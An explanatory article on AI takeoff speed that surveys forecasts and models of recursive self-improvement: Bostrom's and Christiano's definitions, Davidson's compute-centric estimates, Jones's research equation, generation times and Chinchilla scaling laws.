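# Slow AI takeoff: what could delay recursive self-improvement

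## What is a slow takeoff, and what could cause one?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that rivals skilled human researchers to AI that far surpasses them. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and AI has widespread effects on work, science and politics before the takeoff ends. A fast one might be over within months, weeks or even days. The slower the takeoff, the more time governments, companies and researchers would have to notice and correct mistakes, so people who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for years about how fast it would be.

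The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Those machines could then design better ones still, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. AI researchers now speak of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

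Good's argument doesn't specify how quickly machines would improve. Each generation might take an afternoon or ten years to design the next. The research may also get harder as it goes on, and the process accelerates only if the machines' research ability grows faster than the difficulty.

### Definitions of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. He described the process with a simple ratio:

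Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Human researchers supply nearly all of the effort at first, but after a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system's own work drives most of its improvement. Each gain in intelligence then adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom thought that recalcitrance would probably hold steady or fall around the human level. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one.

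Bostrom meant the mathematics in *Superintelligence* only as an illustration. One of his curves rises to infinity after eighteen months, but he cautioned that recalcitrance would stop being constant near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes this caveat in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, its defence of the book.

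People disagree more about how soon the crossover would come. The reading-group guide uses Google to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the company makes searching 10% faster, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches. Google then saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast as it otherwise would. This feedback loop is far too weak to matter. The loop is similarly weak when an AI system helps with one small part of research, and it becomes strong only when AI does a large share of the whole.

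Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also defined takeoff by its duration but used different cutoffs. They called a takeoff slow if it takes years or decades, and fast if it takes months, weeks or days. A three-year takeoff is therefore slow on their scale and moderate on Bostrom's.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, looked at economic output instead of intelligence in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he predicted world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. That became a common definition of slow takeoff. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

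A takeoff that passes this test can still feel very fast. Suppose the world economy grows by 3% a year until the end of 2030. AI then raises growth to 19% a year, so output doubles by the end of 2034, and it doubles again during 2035. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because the four-year doubling came first. Yet the economy has quadrupled in five years, which would have taken 47 years at the old rate. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared such a path to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

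This has led to complaints about the word. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because readers will take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. However, CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* points out that smoothness is separate from duration, since a fast takeoff could follow a predictable curve and a slow one could include surprising jumps. Output can also lag behind capability, so the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separate how quickly AI improves from how quickly its impact on the world grows. For the question of delay, the most important factors are how many years takeoff lasts and whether people can see its effects in time to respond.

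### How developers build and measure AI

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. This gives the model broad knowledge and a command of language.

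The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming exercises or math problems, and a grader scores the attempts. Training strengthens the patterns that led to high scores. A finished model can also do better on a hard question if it uses more computing power while answering, for instance by working through a long chain of reasoning or by trying several solutions and checking them.

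All of these steps use compute, which is computing power measured in arithmetic operations. Developers also need compute to test research ideas before committing to a large training run. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a given level of capability requires less compute. If a new method matches an older model with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. AI can therefore improve because developers buy more chips or find better methods. Forecasters often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute.

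Measuring capability is harder, because models soon reach the top of any single test. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It works out how hard each test is by comparing models that took the same tests, and gives more credit for success on the harder ones. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. When the index began, a rise of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the other widely used measure. The index can overstate a model's capability if its developers tuned it to particular benchmarks.

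An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The evaluation organisation METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to each AI system's success rate at different task lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the figure does not mean that it succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that GPT-5 can work alone for that long.

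The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most real work is messier. The people who set the task times also lacked the background knowledge of someone already working on a project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced colleague.

METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of that update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It also predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of developers' compute. This would be a small example of a delay caused by inputs, because developers can raise spending on a new technique very quickly only while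 it takes up little of their budget.

### Where AI stands, and an early forecast

In December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 161 in Epoch AI's data, 11 points above GPT-5, a model about ten months older. Stronger models have followed. METR has warned since May that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, have declared that the singularity, an older name for runaway technological growth, has begun. A more cautious view is that the world is in an intermediate period, in which AI speeds up research considerably but cannot yet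 run all of it without people.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, was the most detailed early attempt to estimate how many years the transition would take. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. He preferred this to a measure based on economic growth because AI might become far more capable while bottlenecks limited its effect on output.

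Davidson estimated how much effective compute would have to grow between 20% automation and full automation, then divided by how fast it would grow. He guessed that full automation would need about 10,000 times as much, although anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. If AI gave no help with research, effective compute would grow roughly threefold a year, and the transition would take about eight years. When he modeled human investment and its bottlenecks more carefully, the estimate rose to about twelve years. It fell to about five when he let AI automate part of the work on software and chips.

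He then ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The median transition took about three years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Davidson's period ends when AI matches human professionals, which is roughly where a takeoff as defined here begins. His best guess was that AI would then take less than a year to far surpass people. One reason is that training a model takes far more compute than running it. In an example that Astral Codex Ten quotes, a developer trains a human-level system for four months, then uses a tenth of the same computing capacity to run 100 million copies of it, all of which could work on better software.

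The forecast is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043, and he expected the surge in AI investment to begin around 2034, which already looked too late to Astral Codex Ten in 2023. The model also left out shortages of training data and the lag between developing an AI system and using it. Its basic structure has held up better than its dates, because it makes clear which assumptions a slow takeoff needs. Astral Codex Ten tried the interactive version and found the acceleration hard to remove. It disappeared if extra researchers added almost nothing to progress, or if tasks that AI could not do held up everything else. Neither setting seemed to match what economists observe in ordinary industries, although those industries have never added 100 million researchers at once.

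### What could cause a delay

Some delays would come from the limits of current AI methods. Developers rely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from its compute, size and data. If those formulas imply ever smaller gains for each tenfold increase in compute, progress could slow even while spending rises. Models built on the present design may also be unable to acquire some ability that research requires. Capabilities might then reach a plateau, a long stretch with little or no improvement, and ending it would take a better idea rather than more chips.

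Even with a sound method, AI research can run short of chips, electricity, training data and, for now, human judgement. Faster thinking does not automatically produce more of these. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the sceptics' case with a traveller who brings the plans of a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. However well the traveller understands the plans, the Romans must first build up coal, steel, aluminium and microchip industries, which would take centuries. AI research also involves waiting, since a large training run takes months and a chip factory takes years to build. Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that a sufficiently capable AI would find ways around such obstacles, for example by learning more from each experiment. In economic terms, the two sides disagree about whether intelligence is a substitute for the other inputs, and so can make up for a shortage of them, or a complement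 to them, and so cannot.

People could also choose to hold AI back when nothing technical stands in the way. Governments might cap the compute used in a training run, or a company might refuse to let an AI approve changes to its own successor. Such limits are called containment. They can take effect before any natural obstacle appears, but they last only as long as the people who control the technology keep to them, and rivals may not.

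Any of these could postpone the start of a takeoff without making it slower. CeSIA's chapter distinguishes timelines, which concern when powerful AI arrives, from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens from then on. Suppose a chip shortage delays AI that rivals skilled researchers by five years, from 2028 to 2033. The takeoff may also be slower if the shortage continues, but it may run at full speed if the shortage ends in 2033. A delay could also make the takeoff faster by leaving an overhang, which is a store of unused compute, data or methods that developers could exploit all at once after a later advance.

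*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so an earlier start could be acceptable if it makes the takeoff slower. During a takeoff, safety researchers would have powerful systems to test, whereas today they must partly guess what those systems will be like. The argument depends on researchers being able to use the extra time, and on an early start leading to a slower takeoff.

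## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

Better AI can do more research, but the problems that remain after each discovery tend to be harder. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate how these effects oppose each other in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that has published much of the work on this question.

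In one thought experiment, a fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Its first two papers, written over two months, contain enough improvements to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fades even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

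If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, progress speeds up. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. The threshold is when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, so that every doubling takes the same time.

### Jones's research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a more general model of research in which ideas get harder to find. For AI, let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort:

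Growth in A per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If λ is 0.7, it brings only about 1.6 times as much, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. In Jones's model, λ cannot exceed 1.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is zero, a research staff of constant size improves A by the same percentage every year. When β is above zero, that percentage falls as A rises, and growth can stay steady only if the staff keeps growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this has been normal in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

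AI changes the equation because it can supply the effort. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, so A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β). To double, A has to grow by an amount equal to itself, so its doubling time is proportional to A divided by that rate, or A^(β−λ). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

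Small differences in the exponents add up over ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient:

| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, in units of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.23 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 5.8 |

The delay in years also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If efficiency starts out tripling every year, it first doubles in about 7.6 months, and the thousandfold gain takes 19 years if progress fades, 6.3 years if it stays steady, or 3.7 years if it speeds up. If automation makes research eight times as fast from the outset, those times fall to 29 months, 9.5 months and 5.5 months, so even a fading process can be quick if it starts with a large boost.

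### The condition for acceleration

In practice, people and AI still share the research, so effort does not rise in step with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the feedback loop into parts that researchers could measure separately. They ask when AI progress would undergo self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it keeps getting faster although people, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. Their condition is:

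return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The two responses are elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, measured over a period of steady growth. In Jones's equation it equals λ/β.

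Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. AI becomes more capable, which adds to research effort and so raises efficiency further. Progress accelerates if that further gain is larger than 1%. When AI does all the research and effort rises in step with efficiency, the two responses multiply to 1, so the condition requires only that λ be larger than β.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up research considerably. If its strength is 0.5, each gain leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on. Including the original gain, these add up to twice its size, so efficiency eventually grows twice as fast as it would without the loop, provided that outside inputs keep growing. So the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic is compatible with a loop that could not sustain itself.

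Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calibration from public data. They took algorithmic efficiency to be tripling each year and assumed that research effort was too, since staff and the supply of chips had both grown about that fast. This gives a return to research of 1. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they compared the ECI scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. Each doubling of compute added about 4.5 points, and they assumed that a doubling of efficiency would do the same, which makes the response 6.5 in their units.

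The remaining factor must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

The observed figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56.

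### How much the calibration can bear

None of these inputs is secure, and some plausible replacements change the answer. Changing one at a time gives the following results:

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Original calibration | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |
| AI makes researchers twice as productive instead of four times | 0.28 |
| AI makes researchers 1.4 times as productive | 0.14 |
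| The fourfold gain applies only to staff, who make up a third of research inputs | 0.19 |

The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covers all the methods that go into a model, including those used after pretraining. It puts the loop above the threshold only if research effort was still tripling. Effort has probably grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort also grew tenfold a year, the return to research would be back at 1.

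The lower productivity figures come from METR's survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Even if it is accurate, it describes only people's output, and research also needs chips for experiments. An earlier study attributed about a third of frontier models' development cost to researchers' pay. At that share, a fourfold gain in researchers' output would raise total effort to only about 1.6 times its previous level.

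But the 9% may be too low for recent points, because it is an average over 16 points and the benefit of each point has probably been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points had brought no gain, the last eight would have brought about 17% each, which is above the threshold.

Company accounts could provide a better test if they disclosed the share of research spending that goes on running AI, but no company has published this figure. Older estimates of the trade-off between better models and more copies imply that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by AI's share of research spending gives the effect on total research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, the share would have to be about half at the high estimate and essentially 100% at the low one.

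The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same model. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he writes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The table shows how such a gap could arise. The gap is about fivefold if the fourfold gain applies only to staff, and about sevenfold if researchers are 1.4 times as productive. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

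The calibration therefore suggests that the loop was somewhat or far below the threshold in early 2026, but it doesn't rule out a loop slightly above it. The calibration also assumes a fixed number of chips. If better AI earns money that pays for more chips, this adds a second, slower loop.

### What full automation would change

A feedback loop that is too weak to speed up progress while people do much of the research might be strong enough once AI does all of it. For that later stage, Eth and Davidson assumed that AI's research effort would grow in step with its software, so progress would accelerate if each doubling of cumulative research effort produced more than one doubling of software.

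Past research on computer vision gives a central estimate of 1.4 for the return, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. These figures leave out many improvements made after training and new abilities that do not show up as efficiency. After allowing for both, Eth and Davidson guessed that the return for AI software was between 1 and 4.

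They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips. Researchers made the earlier discoveries while their computing power was growing rapidly, and it is uncertain how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. The adjusted range includes values above and below 1, so the historical record does not show whether full automation would lead to acceleration.

Suppose software first doubles in a month. With a return of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, and then progress slows markedly. With a return of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

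Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned these ideas into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They simulated a company that fully automates its AI research, has a fixed amount of compute, and never pauses for people to check the results. They drew three main quantities at random from wide ranges:

- The initial speed-up of software research was between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
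- The return to research was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The most that software could still improve was between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold, or 6 to 16 factors of ten.

The return falls steadily as software approaches its limit, so every simulated explosion eventually ends. In about 60% of cases, AI made more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, in one year, and in about 20% it made more than ten.

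These odds depend as much on the initial speed-up as on acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software research. An eightfold speed-up held for one year would provide eight years' worth, even if the pace never rose again. The evidence for such a speed-up is thin. It includes a survey of five researchers, who estimated that AI progress as a whole would become between 2 and 20 times as fast if 30 AI systems, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each human researcher. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in their exact numbers.

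Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has also become more expensive. This makes runaway growth less likely but doesn't rule it out, because progress can still accelerate while ideas get harder to find.

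Smith also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to progress at AI research as it did at mathematics. AI went from poor to superhuman at problems with checkable answers within a few years, and Patel argues that much of AI research is checkable too. His argument is a reason to expect full automation of AI research soon. The speed of a takeoff would depend on how much progress research yields after that, and his argument is weaker evidence about this.

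### Would more intelligence bring smaller gains?

An older objection is that more intelligence may add little to a machine's skill at designing AI. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this argument in 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, using chess programs as his example. For more than 30 years, chips and algorithms had improved exponentially, yet the programs' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line. If designing AI works the same way, a machine's skill as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence at time T would then grow roughly as T × log(T), which is barely faster than a straight line and too slow for an intelligence explosion.

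The choice of scale weakens the comparison. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The same chess programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grew exponentially.

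Similarly, each doubling of compute adds a roughly constant number of points to the ECI. Progress can still accelerate if each point raises research effort by the same percentage. At 15% per point, 16 points would multiply effort about ninefold. Felten's outcome would follow if each point instead added a fixed amount. At 15% of the original effort per point, 16 points would multiply effort only 3.4 times, and the last point would raise it by less than 5%.

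The evidence so far fits Felten's picture poorly, because researchers seem to gain more from each new point than they did a few years ago, though that trend could reverse at higher levels. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on growth assumptions without enough support.

### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

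Progress may meet the condition only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and they think one is likely because AI will help with some parts of model development more than others.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's compute use by a factor of ten, overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. If it cuts it by a factor of a hundred, overall efficiency rises 1.98-fold. Even reducing that process's compute use to zero would only double overall efficiency, because the other process would still use as much compute as before. Further progress then depends on whoever can improve the other process.

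A spurt can also end because a method is already close to its limit. If the code that carries out a model's calculations uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster. It may help less with new model designs, which take expensive training runs to test. A company might therefore accelerate rapidly for several months, then return to roughly its earlier pace. How long the slower period lasts would depend on when AI learns to do the remaining work.

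Acceleration could also be limited to certain abilities. The feedback loop depends on AI getting better at AI research, not at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. In a narrow acceleration, AI improves ever faster at tasks with quick and reliable checks, such as programming and mathematics, while its broader abilities improve at an ordinary rate. In a broad acceleration, AI also improves ever faster at skills used across most of the economy.

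If AI progress accelerated only in some areas, AI might solve famous mathematical problems and discover new materials while making slow progress in work where success is hard to define. A lack of training data, for example, could hold back those broader skills. The delay might not last, because a narrow system could discover a better method of learning and apply it to other areas.

This also limits what we can learn about a takeoff from the usual measures. Ord notes that METR's time horizon could rise to infinity without AI surpassing people in general. An infinite time horizon would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's set, however long the tasks were.

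### The time each generation takes

With λ at 1 and β at 0.8 in Jones's equation, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would take only 7.7 times as long as the first. Few if any researchers expect AI to become infinitely capable. The result comes partly from treating improvement as continuous, as though every gain immediately helped to produce the next.

Someone has to find each improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount of capability. Capability can then become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to have a finite total length.

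Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. The AIs now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If a doubling can never take less than three months, the pace settles at four doublings a year. Speed then grows 16-fold annually, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate no longer rises.

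A minimum generation time doesn't limit how much AI improves in each generation. If every generation added the square of the current level, a system that started at 2 would go to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million in four steps. Ord considers it quite plausible that each generation would instead bring a roughly constant percentage gain. In that case, AI would at first improve at a steady human pace, accelerate as automation shortened the generations, continue at a faster steady rate once they couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off near some limit.

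The generation time varies widely across kinds of research. Rewriting the software tools around a model can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower ones advanced too.

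Pretraining is the most immediate constraint, since a leading model may need several months of continuous computation. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If methods became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute. Repeating this would let progress keep accelerating. Ord expects that developers will eventually be unable to shorten training any further, and that progress would then continue without accelerating.

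In a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson estimated how much retraining would delay an explosion. If training runs initially last 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months in all but very extreme cases. If they initially last 30 days, it takes about twice as long and usually more than seven months.

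Training time could therefore stretch an explosion from a few months to most of a year or longer. For a much longer delay, each run would also have to bring only a modest improvement. If every model took 100 days to train and was only twice as efficient as the last, a thousandfold gain would take about 2.7 years.

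## Do scaling laws lead to a plateau?

How much AI improves from one generation to the next depends partly on how much extra compute helps. Before training a large model, developers estimate this by fitting a scaling law to a series of much smaller ones and using it to predict how well the large model will perform.

A scaling law applies to one training method and one kind of data, so it can't predict when researchers will find a better method. The best-known laws also describe how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, which is only loosely related to whether the model can fix a program or run an experiment.

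### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Their formula takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they built to test their predictions:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).
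- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra error that comes from having a finite model.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra error that comes from limited training.
- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It represents the unpredictability of text itself, since even a perfect predictor cannot know exactly which word a writer will choose next.

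A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D operations. If a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data, the reducible error (everything except E) is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published exponents of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, halving the reducible error takes about 90 times as much compute.

That figure is sensitive to how researchers fit the curve. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues read 240 of the original results off a published chart and found that the published formula matched them poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another fit, to 217 of the training runs.

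| Fit | α | β | E | Compute needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.69 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.82 | 49 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 1.91 | 33 times |

All three fits imply steep diminishing returns, but the resulting delay depends on how fast compute grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. If it grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, developers could halve the reducible error in about three years on the original figures, or 2.3 years on the most recent ones. If compute only doubled each year, halving the error would take 6.5 years on the original figures, or 5 on the most recent ones.

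Poor returns can also be the fault of the method. An earlier scaling law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and far more training data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. (Equal growth also makes the supply of human text more important.)

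### Diminishing returns, floors and plateaus

People who talk about a "wall" in AI often confuse diminishing returns with a hard floor on error or a plateau in useful ability. The Chinchilla formula has diminishing returns throughout, because each halving of the reducible error requires multiplying compute by the same large factor. Error can still fall steadily if compute grows exponentially.

In the formula, E is the floor below which loss cannot fall. The unrounded original fit puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.92, of which 1.69 is the floor. Halving the remainder would lower the total only to 1.81, so a chart of total loss would look nearly flat even though half of the avoidable error was gone. The fits disagree about where the floor is, and it limits only the prediction of text, not the ability to solve problems.

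A plateau in useful ability would mean that models stopped getting better at tasks people care about. Average loss is a poor guide to this. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on getting a step of reasoning right, and a better model gives those tokens a probability of 90% instead of 10%. Its average loss is only about 0.002 lower, but it may complete arguments that the earlier model could not.

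Small reductions in error also matter more on long tasks. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps, it has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that length to 138 steps. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so this is only an illustration.

Steady improvement can produce sudden jumps on a benchmark as well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, which assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

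score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how steep the curve is. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute raises a(c − d) by 2, starting from −4. The score rises from 2% to 12%, then to 50%, 88% and 98%. Capability rises by the same amount each time, but someone looking only at this benchmark would see slow progress, then a rapid rise, then a plateau.

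Ho and colleagues also found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises with capability. Together, these estimates imply that using ten times as much training compute with the same method would multiply the time horizon by about four. Under the original Chinchilla exponents, the same increase would cut the reducible error by only 30%. The fourfold figure is a rough estimate based on three families of Meta's Llama models, with separate estimates ranging from about three to five and a half.

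### The supposed wall of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, news outlets reported that the leading companies' newest pretrained models had improved less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far. It was expensive to run, and many users found it only a little better than GPT-4o. Critics took this as confirmation that scaling had reached its limit.

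The scores that Ho and colleagues calculated give a different impression. On their scale, which predates the ECI, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

| Model | Release | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 |

GPT-4.5 was 0.49 units above GPT-4. OpenAI did not publish its training compute, but if it used ten times as much as GPT-4, then judging by the Llama models, compute alone should have added about 0.39. Better methods presumably added something too, so GPT-4.5 roughly matched the earlier trend. It probably disappointed people partly because o1 had already done better.

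OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that companies mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023 and that reinforcement learning became "a new focus of scaling" in 2024.

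Progress then sped up. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Ho and colleagues found that the pace had nearly doubled, although their best estimate of when this happened was April 2024, several months before those models came out. Their test is unreliable, because it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Many of the benchmarks involve mathematics and programming, where reasoning helps most, so progress in other kinds of work may have sped up less.

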